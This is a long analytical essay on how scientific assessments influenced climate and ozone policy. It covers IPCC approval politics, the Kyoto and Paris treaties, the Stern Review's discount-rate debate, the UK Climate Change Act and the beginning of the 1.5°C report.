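In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The main obstacles by then were money and access to technology. Developing countries wanted help with the change, pointing out that industrial countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. Industrial countries set up a fund to pay for it but refused to make their companies license the new technology. Ozone was still an easier problem than climate change, since a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and expected to profit from replacing them.

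The Ozone Trends Panel deserves some of the credit for London, but probably not most of it. American lawmakers had called for a stronger treaty in November 1987, after the first results from the Antarctic flights. Those results were enough to show that halving CFC use would not close the hole, and the treaty required a review in 1990 anyway. The panel added evidence of ozone loss over Europe and North America, and it prompted a public commitment from DuPont, the largest producer. Thomas called that commitment "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be ready soon. Without the panel, governments might have agreed to a phase-out a year or two later, or settled in 1990 for a slower one.

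The controls kept tightening after London. In 1991 DuPont cited new measurements from the Arctic and urged the EPA to speed up its timetable. President George Bush then announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont was by then less satisfied with the results. Congress had taxed the extra profits on CFCs and limited some of the replacements, and electronics manufacturers had learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs or their replacements.

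## Negotiating records: IPCC reports and the climate treaties

The founders of the IPCC copied the idea of a single international assessment for all governments, which Robert Watson had promoted in the ozone talks. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) suspects they drew the wrong lesson, because he thinks public concern did more than scientific agreement to bring about the ozone rules.

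The climate record is long enough to test whether scientific assessments lead governments to act. The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990, and a treaty or major conference followed each within about two years. The same governments approved the reports and negotiated the treaties, and observers took notes at both kinds of meeting. These records show which findings governments were willing to endorse, but seldom their reasons.

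### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments decide whether to produce an IPCC report and when it is due. Officials, observer organisations and academics then draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments must approve it. De Pryck, who has observed IPCC meetings since 2014, describes in *Governmental Approval* delegates weighing each term for how people might use it in the treaty talks, and oil producers opposing the words "fossil fuel". According to the Pacific news service PINA, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that governments had cut or replaced "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in many places in the outlines for the current, seventh cycle.

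Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors form three working groups, on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The sixth cycle involved 782 authors, 66,000 scientific articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*. Experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. At this stage the authors learn which sentences a government is likely to refuse. De Pryck says some therefore censor themselves, while others keep the sentence and prepare to defend it.

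IPCC reports express certainty in fixed terms on two scales. "Confidence", from very low to very high, is a judgement of how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. "Likelihood" is a probability: "likely" means at least 66% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, with "very likely" and "extremely likely" in between. A "likely" range can therefore leave a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside it. If half of that chance is above the range, a city that builds its sea wall to the top of the range has about a one-in-six chance of building it too low.

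Approving the summary for policymakers usually takes a week. Delegates go through it sentence by sentence on a screen, while the authors respond from a podium. If a few delegates object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the sentence goes to a contact group co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes without a vote when no delegate asks to speak.

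IPCC authors have some power, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. But governments can agree to delete a statement, and in 2014 they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. John Broome, a philosopher who had helped to write it, recalled that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

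### What governments deleted and what they kept

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The longer technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line, said that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had had only limited effects on global emissions because some countries had not ratified it, some had missed their targets, and the targets covered only part of the world economy. The approved summary says only that the protocol "offers lessons" for reaching the goal of the climate convention. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the draft text on that subject.

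Governments also refused a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income. De Pryck explains that both items had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want those implications in the summary. The deleted material remained in the longer documents, but negotiators could no longer cite it as something their governments had approved. *Politics of approval* describes how authors and delegates reuse text lost at such meetings elsewhere.

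Approval can also give official standing to an idea that powerful governments dislike. In September 2013 the authors of the physical science report proposed to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a given limit. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide emitted so far, so, leaving other gases aside,

remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far) / *k*

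where *k* is the warming per tonne. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Each further tenth of a degree therefore corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, or nearly six years of fossil emissions at the 2026 rate.

China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass. The IPCC authors had expected this opposition and carefully prepared the supporting text. Ten years later, at the Dubai climate conference, governments expressed concern that the carbon budget for the Paris goal was small and shrinking fast. Someone could have raised the idea in the talks without the IPCC, but opponents would have found it easier to keep out.

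Supporters of line-by-line approval say it "builds ownership of the science", as Katharine Mach, who studied the process, told Carnegie Science. But after approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a note put in the minutes that it did not endorse all the findings.

### Six reports and six milestones

The table pairs each completed IPCC cycle with the next step in the treaty talks. The report dates come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute over the next cycle.

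| Report | Finding on human influence | Next treaty milestone | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will cause warming, but the warming so far could be natural | Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | A shared goal without binding cuts |
| 1995 | A "discernible human influence" on climate | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding targets for industrial countries, but the US never ratified |
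| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming | Bonn and Marrakesh agreements on Kyoto's rules, 2001 | The protocol took effect in 2005 without the US |
| 2007 | The same, now very likely | Bali plan, 2007, for a deal in Copenhagen in 2009 | Voluntary pledges instead of a treaty |
| 2013–14 | Humans are extremely likely the dominant cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nearly every country set its own target |
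| 2021–23 | Human influence is unequivocal | First global stocktake, 2023 | A call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems |

In 1996, critics fiercely attacked the IPCC's statement that there was a discernible human influence on climate. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* dates the word "unequivocal" to 2007, but that year's report applied the word to the warming, not to its human cause.

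Certainty about the cause of climate change rose with every IPCC report, but the treaties did not become steadily stricter. Governments agreed to binding targets in Kyoto, when the evidence of human influence was merely "discernible", and to voluntary ones in Paris, when it was "extremely likely", though Paris is stronger in that it covers far more countries. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* makes the common claim that the panel "underpinned" both treaties, but the sequence in the table is not enough to show that each report produced the milestone that followed.

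The size of the cuts did not follow from the science either. Grundmann notes that scientists working with the IPCC thought carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60% to stabilise the climate at its then-current level. In Kyoto, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12.

### Which decisions cite a report

Governments cited IPCC findings in all five of the decisions below, or in the talks that led to them. But in every case they had set a date for the decision, or at least a deadline, before they had the finished report.

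| Decision | Use of the report | What had already set the date |
|---|---|---|
| UN mandate for treaty talks, December 1990 | The General Assembly noted the first report | In 1989 it had called for a convention and set the Rio conference for 1992 |
| Geneva declaration, July 1996 | Ministers endorsed the second report as a basis for stronger action | In April 1995, in Berlin, governments had set a deadline of 1997 for new commitments |
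| Bali plan, December 2007 | Governments said they were responding to the fourth report | Kyoto's first targets ran out in 2012 |
| Paris Agreement, December 2015 | Delegates had questioned authors of the fifth report in an expert dialogue | In 2011, in Durban, governments had set a deadline of 2015 |
| Global stocktake, December 2023 | Governments repeated the sixth report's figures for emission cuts | The Paris Agreement had set the year |

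The treaty calendar therefore explains most of the timing. The IPCC also plans its reports around that calendar where it can, so a report and a conference may fall close together only because they were planned that way. Any influence the reports had should appear in what governments agreed to, and the evidence of that is mixed.

The strongest evidence that an IPCC report influenced the negotiations comes from the Geneva conference. The American delegation accepted the second report's conclusions and for the first time supported legally binding targets. Ministers then issued a declaration telling their negotiators to speed up work on a binding protocol, though the conference only took note of it rather than adopting it, because oil producers and several other governments objected. The 1997 deadline cannot explain the move toward binding targets, since governments could have met it with another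 voluntary agreement. But the Clinton administration was already sympathetic to climate action, and the report may mainly have given it a respectable reason to act.

In Bali the European Union wanted the plan to say that industrial countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020, a range taken from the fourth report. The United States refused. The negotiators settled on a footnote that cited the pages containing the range but left out the numbers. A delegation could accept the report as sound and still keep the report's most demanding figure out of the plan.

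In an expert dialogue held between 2013 and 2015, before the Paris conference, delegates had unusually direct contact with the science. They questioned IPCC authors and other experts in person about whether a limit of 2°C was adequate. The officials who ran the dialogue concluded that 2°C was not a safe level of warming and that governments should treat it as an upper limit. This probably strengthened the negotiating position of the small island states, which had been demanding a limit of 1.5°C since before the Copenhagen conference. But the same officials described the science on 1.5°C as less robust, and the IPCC published its full report on that goal only after governments had adopted it.

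IPCC authors also took part in the workshops of the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that the IPCC authors challenged countries' weak arguments, and so established that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal. Hare has long advocated that goal, but the final text supports part of his account. In it, governments recognised that the goal required emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 from 2019 levels, figures from the IPCC's sixth report, but they did not commit any country to its share.

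Without the IPCC, governments would probably still have adopted a climate convention in 1992 and reached some kind of agreement in 1997 and 2015. But negotiators would have had fewer agreed numbers, and each delegation would have had more room to bring its own science. The reports seem to have limited what governments could credibly deny more than they affected how much governments were willing to pay.

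### The Senate, Kyoto and Copenhagen

The US Senate approved the climate convention unanimously in 1992, when the IPCC could not yet tell human warming from natural change. In July 1997, after the panel had detected a human influence, senators voted 95 to 0 against signing any protocol that bound industrial countries without binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Under the linear model, the stronger evidence should have made the Senate more willing to act. The difference was that the protocol, unlike the convention, would require specific emissions cuts.

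In the resolution, the senators based their objection on cost and on what other countries would do, and did not dispute the IPCC's findings. This fits the earlier calculation about joint action, in which acting is worth less to a country that expects its competitors to hold back. Grundmann writes that President Clinton and Vice-President Gore accepted the IPCC's conclusions but were "held hostage" by the Senate. Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it for ratification. The head of the American delegation said in 2000 that "nations can only negotiate abroad what they believe they can ratify at home."

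Grundmann thinks advocates also neglected the public. During the ozone talks, American officials and environmental groups had campaigned in Europe to win over reluctant governments. He finds no comparable European campaign in the United States on climate, and suggests that Europeans trusted the IPCC to persuade everyone. His own figures only partly support this view. American news outlets ran 1,640 major stories on climate in the month around the Kyoto conference, ten times as many as around the Berlin conference of 1995. The Senate's position did not change, although a burst of coverage puts less pressure on politicians than a long campaign.

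President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, less than two months after governments had approved the summary in which the IPCC attributed most recent warming to greenhouse gases. He cited the exemption of China and India, harm to the economy, and incomplete scientific knowledge. The White House then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the evidence, and in June the academy broadly agreed with the IPCC. Bush acknowledged the academy's findings in a speech but continued to oppose the protocol, so scientific doubt cannot have been his main reason.

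The Copenhagen conference in December 2009 was the most visible failure. Governments had given themselves two years to agree on a successor to Kyoto, and they had a stronger IPCC report than any before it. But they disagreed over who should be bound and who should pay. A small group of leaders produced a short accord with voluntary pledges, and the full conference only took note of it. The accord said that deep cuts were necessary "according to science" and cited the IPCC's fourth report. Governments had cited the same report in their earlier plan for reaching an agreement, so a citation is poor evidence of a report's influence.

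Some politicians may never have taken in the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians* reports that British members of parliament underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak. Better communication might help with that, but it would not have won over the people blocking the protocol in 1997 or 2001, who objected mainly to its terms.

### Do the procedures understate the risk?

If a panel needs broad agreement, its authors may leave out the most worrying possibilities because those are the hardest to agree on. Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, compared IPCC projections with what later happened. They found that the physical science reports had more often underestimated than overestimated several changes, including sea-level rise. They attributed this mainly to scientists' habits of restraint and scepticism,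 so removing governments from the process would not necessarily correct it.

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In 2001 the IPCC expected it to add little to sea level this century. Satellites then showed glaciers flowing faster than the models could reproduce. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists who wrote the 2007 report and traced how the old consensus collapsed before a new one had formed. The report's writers could not agree on a projection, partly because of the new evidence and partly because of how the IPCC had put together and divided the writing teams. The report's summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

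Omitting a quantity from a total has the same effect as setting it to zero. Suppose the panel agrees that other sources will raise sea level by 40 centimetres, and three experts expect the ice sheet to add 0, 10 and 50 centimetres. Using their average would bring the total to 60. If the panel omits the ice sheet because the experts disagree, it publishes 40, the most optimistic expert's total. The 2007 report warned in its text that larger values were possible, but a planner or journalist in a hurry was more likely to use the number.

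In *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011) found that assessments of ozone and of the ice sheet dealt fairly well with uncertainty about the values to put into a model, but much worse with the possibility that the model itself might be wrong or incomplete. The ozone assessors found new ways to combine information about very uncertain outcomes, while those working on the ice sheet had made little such progress.

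A panel has a practical reason to be cautious, since it may lose the trust it needs if it overstates a danger. In its 2007 report on impacts, the IPCC wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The mistake was one sentence in nearly a thousand pages, but *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* reports that it and the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails led the IPCC to change its procedures. The incomplete sea-level range caused no comparable scandal. Authors who noticed this difference had good reason to fear overstatement more than understatement.

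But this defence is a stronger argument for being careful about the most likely value than for leaving out bad outcomes. A panel can protect its credibility by reporting an unlikely danger and labelling it as unlikely, as the IPCC did in 2021. Its likely ranges for sea level rise by 2100 ran from 28 centimetres to about 1 metre, depending on emissions, and it added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres if emissions were very high.

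Some evidence suggests that the summaries exaggerate. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports a study by Galiani and colleagues in which three AI language models rated the wording of climate texts. All three rated the summaries for policymakers as more extreme than the technical summaries behind them. The assessments could still understate the risk, because the study compares one IPCC text with another, whereas Brysse and colleagues compared projections with the later climate. A short summary will also sound more alarming than a long one if it includes only the most important findings. But the assessments have also overestimated some changes. The 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. Warming over the next thirty years was closer to 0.2°C a decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than its authors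 had assumed.

Understating the risk would have changed decisions only where a government was close to its threshold for acting. A projection of another 20 centimetres of sea-level rise is very unlikely to have changed the Senate's position in 1997, but it could matter a good deal to a coastal city deciding how high to build.

### The seventh cycle and the American withdrawal

In each of the IPCC's first six cycles, governments agreed on a timetable for the reports within two years. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and by December 2026 governments still had not agreed on one. They disagree about whether all three working group reports should appear before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. At the first stocktake, governments invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the second.

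*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options for the report schedule that emerged at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October. Under two of them, the last report would come out in September or October 2028. Under the other two, governments would get the report on cutting emissions in February or July 2029, too late for the stocktake.

Dozens of countries, including many small island states and several European governments, want all three reports in 2028. The Netherlands said that later delivery would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the reports. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal supporters of a slower schedule. They argue that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish their work, and that their governments need more time to review the drafts. The first group is appealing to what Cash and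 colleagues call salience, and the second to what they call legitimacy.

Both arguments have substance, but they do not fully explain the deadlock. The IPCC's scientific leaders offered longer review periods within a 2028 schedule, and governments still could not agree. De Pryck found some of the comments on inclusion legitimate, but also told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction". Governments have argued about the date at six meetings in a row, which suggests that both sides expect the reports to affect the negotiations.

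They may be overestimating the effect. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate convention, thought that even reports published in 2028 would come rather late, because countries need them when the stocktake begins collecting information. He expected such reports to put more pressure on countries, but not to change the "fundamental calculations of interest". Governments could also use the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports or data from the International Energy Agency. Hare worries that without an IPCC report, weaker sources would be considered as well.

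The timetable dispute has also affected the IPCC's funding, because each proposed budget favours one schedule or another. In an open letter, scientists working on the reports warned about funding and delays (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to join (*Q&A*, 2026).

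Governments put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in the spring that publication in time for the stocktake depended on a decision by the end of 2026, so a 2028 schedule is in serious doubt.

The United States has largely left the process. In January 2026 President Trump announced that it would withdraw from both the climate convention and the IPCC. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after written notice. The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending sessions, nominating authors or paying into the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal found that the United States had done none of these since 2025. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC session for the first time since the panel's founding,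 and it paid nothing into the budget.

Over the IPCC's history the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor. When Trump cut the funding in his first term, other countries made up the difference. This time the cut coincided with what the IPCC called an "accelerating decline" in contributions generally. American scientists are still taking part. The three working groups include 55 authors from US institutions, and charities and universities have been raising money for their travel. But if American officials stay away from the approval sessions, they will have no say in the wording of the next summaries, and a future administration will find it easier to claim that the United States never agreed to them.

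## Parliamentary records: the Stern Review and the UK Climate Change Act

The American senators who blocked the Kyoto Protocol objected to its cost, an objection that better evidence about the cause of warming could not resolve. In July 2005 Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, commissioned a review of the economics from Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Stern published it on 30 October 2006, according to Bird's *A Stern warning on global warming*. Two years later the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The review does not appear to have caused the Act, because the government had promised the law more than two weeks before the review came out.

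### A review from the Treasury

Brown's department, the Treasury, had been one of the main obstacles to stronger climate policy. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, describe how it and the trade ministry dominated climate policy before 2006. Both ministries wanted to put a price on carbon and otherwise intervene as little as possible. They could have dismissed an estimate of climate damage from the environment ministry, but the Treasury could not so easily dismiss its own. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the Treasury's sponsorship made the review credible and salient to people who manage budgets. The review's legitimacy is more open to question, because the Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* describes it as designed to establish the economic case for action, which suggests that the government already had an answer in mind.

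The review, *The Economics of Climate Change*, estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever". Including a wider range of risks could raise that estimate to 20% or more. The review put the cost of avoiding the worst effects at about 1% of output a year. These estimates provide the loss and the cost needed for the earlier calculation of when a government should act.

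The review's 5% is a constant yearly loss, starting now, that would be as bad as the damage in Stern's model, most of which comes long after 2100. It is not a forecast for any particular year, and it depends heavily on how much weight the distant future gets. Carter and Jacobs describe the figure simply as yearly damage, and many politicians probably read it the same way.

The comparison also covered the world as a whole. Britain produced about 2% of global emissions, so it could not avoid much of the damage by acting alone. The Stern Review showed that a joint effort would be worth its cost, but it did not show that Britain would gain by acting first.

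### Deriving the discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. They do this for two reasons. People may care less about the future simply because it is later, which economists call pure time preference and write as *δ*. People in the future will also probably be richer, and an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

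The second reason depends on a number, *η*, for how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if *η* is 2, a quarter as much. A high *η* therefore gives a lot of weight to inequality, both among people today and between generations.

If consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, it is (1 + *g*)ᵗ times as high after *t* years. The value today of one pound in *t* years is then

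1 / [(1 + *δ*)ᵗ × (1 + *g*)^(*ηt*)]

A single discount rate *r* gives the same value if 1 + *r* = (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *g*)^*η*. For small percentages this is very nearly

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Stern set *δ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He accepted only one reason for pure time preference, which was that humanity might not survive, and 0.1% a year implies nearly a 10% chance of extinction within a century. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had built one of the first models linking the climate and the economy, set *δ* at 1.5%, *η* at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives 5.5%.

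| Values used | *δ* | *η* | *g* | Discount rate | Value today of £1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Stern, but with *η* at 2 | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | £70,000 |
| Stern, but with *η* at 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 1.3% | 4.0% | £20,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

At Stern's rate it is worth spending 53 times as much to prevent the same damage as at Nordhaus's.

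The choice affects the headline figure just as strongly. Suppose climate change costs nothing for a century and then 6% of output every year. With *η* at 1, growth cancels out, because richer people lose more pounds but each pound matters proportionately less, so the weight given to each year depends only on *δ*. If *δ* is 0.1% a year, the years after the first century get about 90% of the total weight, and the damage is equivalent to losing 5.4% of output every year from now on. If *δ* is 1.5%, they get about 23%, and the equivalent loss is 1.4%, not far above Stern's estimate of the cost of action.

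### The objections and Stern's reply

Nordhaus objected in 2007 that Stern's discount rate was far below what investors earn. At 5.5%, £4,700 invested today grows to £1 million in a century. Someone who spends £249,000 now to prevent £1 million of damage in a century therefore leaves descendants worse off than someone who invests the money for them. Nordhaus also imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.1% of world consumption every year from 2200. On Stern's assumptions, people should give up 56% of a year's consumption now to remove it, which Nordhaus thought absurd.

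The investment argument is sound if somebody actually sets the money aside, keeps it invested for a hundred years and gives it to the people who suffer the damage. No government has such a fund. Without one, the choice is between preventing the damage and spending the money on ourselves.

Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge University accepted Stern's low *δ* but thought *η* should be between 2 and 4. He tested Stern's values by asking how much they would tell people to save. In a simple economy where savings earn 4% and are the only source of growth, the best share of income to save is

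(4 − *δ*) / (4 × *η*)

In Dasgupta's example, Stern's values imply that each generation should save 97.5% of its income for the sake of richer descendants. With *η* at 3, the share falls to 32.5%. Stern and his colleagues replied that technical progress makes descendants richer even without saving, so a realistic model would give a much lower figure. Their reply weakens Dasgupta's example, but it does not justify setting *η* at 1.

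Martin Weitzman of Harvard University suggested that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. His own best guess for the discount rate was 6%, but he pointed out that nobody knows the correct rate for a century ahead. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, the £1 million is worth about £127,000 today on average, which corresponds to a constant rate of 2.1%. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a reason to use a lower one. He also thought that a small chance of catastrophic warming could matter more than the choice of rate, and that governments should treat climate policy partly as insurance.

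Stern replied mainly on ethical grounds. He argued that giving people's welfare less weight because they will be born later discriminates by date of birth. Market rates show how people trade off years within their own lives, and the unborn do not take part in markets. In 2008 he accepted that a higher *η* was defensible, but also said the review had underestimated the risks.

More climate research could not have resolved most of this disagreement, because *δ* and *η* are largely judgements about what we owe other people. This fits Sarewitz's view that disputes about values often look like technical ones. But the policy proposals differed less than the table suggests. Nordhaus also wanted a carbon price, starting low and rising over time, so the economists disagreed mainly about how fast to act. Carter and Jacobs do not mention the discount rate in their account of British politics.

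### The campaign that started first

The idea for the law came from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. In late 2004 Bryony Worthington, one of its campaigners, noticed that British emissions had stopped falling although the government kept publishing strategies to reduce them. She thought a target for a single distant year let ministers put off action, and wanted legal limits on total emissions over successive five-year periods up to 2050. In *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Carter and Childs use campaign documents and interviews to trace what followed.

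| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2005 | MPs from three parties introduce the group's draft bill |
| 25 May 2005 | Friends of the Earth launches its campaign, the Big Ask |
| July 2005 | Brown commissions the Stern Review |
| 1 September 2006 | The Conservative leader, David Cameron, and the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman back a bill |
| By 13 October 2006 | David Miliband, the environment secretary, promises legislation |
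| 30 October 2006 | Stern publishes his review |
| 15 November 2006 | The government announces a Climate Change Bill |
| 28 October 2008 | The Commons passes the act |

The campaigners concentrated on individual members of parliament (MPs), and found that about 200 postcards from constituents were usually enough to get an MP to sign a parliamentary motion calling for the bill. More than 200 MPs had signed by July 2005, 380 by the time Cameron joined, and 412 of the 646 by November 2006, including a majority of every party.

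Cameron had become Conservative leader in December 2005 and was using the environment to change his party's image. Miliband did not want a climate law at first. That autumn, as reporters constantly asked whether he would introduce one, he said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Cameron's support also made it easier for Miliband to persuade the rest of the cabinet, because the opposition could no longer attack the bill.

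### How much the review contributed

Miliband made his promise before the Stern Review was published, so its published findings cannot explain it. Ministers may have seen drafts, since the Treasury had commissioned the work, but neither study records that the drafts influenced the decision. Brown had also acted before publication. In June 2006 Miliband persuaded him to accept the tightest limit under discussion for British companies in the European carbon market, although Brown's own officials wanted the loosest.

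The two studies are not independent, because the political scientist Neil Carter co-wrote both. His co-authors also had a stake in the events they describe. Mike Childs worked on the campaign, and Michael Jacobs advised Brown from 2004 to 2010, so Jacobs had a reason to credit a review that Brown commissioned. Yet in their article, he and Carter name Friends of the Earth as the principal force in 2005 and 2006, and report that everyone they interviewed considered Cameron's shift critical. This makes the ranking more believable than if it came only from campaigners.

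The review probably mattered more after the promise than before it. Press coverage of climate change jumped when the review appeared. Business groups began to quote it and to talk of a "low carbon economy", and in 2007 the main employers' organisation supported stronger targets. A senior civil servant told Carter and Jacobs that the review had been very important in building the economic case for acting now. It does not seem to have persuaded the Treasury, which opposed the European Union's renewable energy targets in 2007 and had misgivings about the first carbon budgets in 2009.

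Campaigners and MPs then spent two years strengthening the bill. The March 2007 draft set a target of a 60% cut in emissions by 2050. In June 2008, more than 80 Labour MPs demanded an 80% cut, and the government accepted that figure in October on the advice of the new Committee on Climate Change. Cameron had proposed an independent committee of this kind five days before the Stern Review was published. The committee recommends an emissions limit for each five-year period, and Parliament votes on it. Like the ozone treaty, the law tied regular assessments to decisions. The committee can only advise, but one official said ministers felt they "couldn't really do less" than it recommended.

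The government would almost certainly still have introduced a bill in November 2006 without the Stern Review, though business might have fought it harder. Without the campaign, Cameron would have had no draft law to adopt, and the Labour government would probably have waited if not for him.

### Australia's Garnaut Review

Australia had a similar review but a different result. In April 2007 Kevin Rudd, then leader of the Labor opposition, and the state governments asked the economist Ross Garnaut to study the costs of climate change and of acting on it. Garnaut reported in September 2008, when Rudd was prime minister. His discount rates, 1.35% and 2.65%, were close to Stern's, and he too found that action was worth its cost. He recommended requiring companies to buy permits for their emissions.

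Both parties went into the 2007 election promising emissions trading. In late 2009 the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support Rudd's scheme. His party replaced him by a single vote with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme, and the Senate rejected it the next day. The Greens also voted against it, because they thought it was too weak. Labor later needed the Greens to govern, and together they passed a carbon price that started in July 2012 at 23 Australian dollars a tonne. Abbott campaigned against it as a tax, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014.

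The comparison supports Carter and Jacobs' emphasis on party competition. In Britain each party tried to appear greener than the others during the bill's passage, whereas in Australia one party found it could win by opposing the policy. But Australia also depended heavily on coal for electricity and exports, and the policies themselves differed. A carbon price appears in household bills at once, while the British act set targets and left later governments to decide who would pay. A British carbon tax might also have split the parties in 2008.

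### The Act in 2026

The British consensus has since broken down. Carter (2014), in *The politics of climate change in the UK*, described how criticism from the right was already making climate a partisan issue under Cameron's coalition government. *The political sustainability of climate policy* argued at about the same time that legal targets do not guarantee lasting political support.

The Act is still in force, and since 2019 it has required net zero emissions by 2050. In June 2026 the government proposed the seventh carbon budget, which requires emissions 87% below 1990 levels by 2040 (Holder, 2026, *Seventh Carbon Budget*). The Commons approved it on 24 June by 332 votes to 94 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported the target, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*).

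The Conservatives helped bring about the Climate Change Act, but in October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if the party wins a majority at the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). The Commons timetable for 2 September 2026 included a repeal motion from the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie (UK Parliament, 2026, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*). The ten minute rule allows an MP to propose a bill in a short speech, but such bills seldom become law. Reform UK also campaigns against net zero. In its 2026 programme, *Our Pledges To You*, the party promises to remove carbon costs from energy bills, which it says would save households £90 a year.

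A government can also keep the Act and miss its targets. In June the Climate Change Committee found that emissions were not falling fast enough, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) reported that campaigners warned in October that imminent decisions on the Rosebank oil field, Heathrow airport, electric cars and heat pumps could together breach the legal limits. Repeal would need a vote in Parliament, where supporters of the Act have a comfortable majority until the next general election, due by August 2029.

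## Protest surveys and media counts: the 1.5°C report

The net zero target that British parties now dispute grew out of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, published on 8 October 2018. Millions of people joined climate strikes over the following year, but the report did not start them. The first striker, Greta Thunberg, had sat down outside the Swedish parliament seven weeks before it came out.

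### A target chosen before the research

In 2010 governments formally adopted a limit of 2°C. They added 1.5°C as a more ambitious aim in the Paris Agreement of 2015, largely at the urging of small island states. They also invited the IPCC to deliver a report on 1.5°C in 2018. One purpose of the report was to help governments prepare their national pledges, according to a chapter by Lidskog and Sundqvist in De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022).

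The IPCC had little research on 1.5°C of warming to assess. Scientists studying the effects of a particular amount of warming had mostly chosen 2°C or 4°C, one of them explained in Carbon Brief's *Scientists*. Dann Mitchell of the University of Bristol, who contributed to the report, told Physics World that the 1.5°C target "caught many scientists off guard". Researchers then hurried to get papers accepted before the IPCC's cutoff in May 2018, according to The Conversation.

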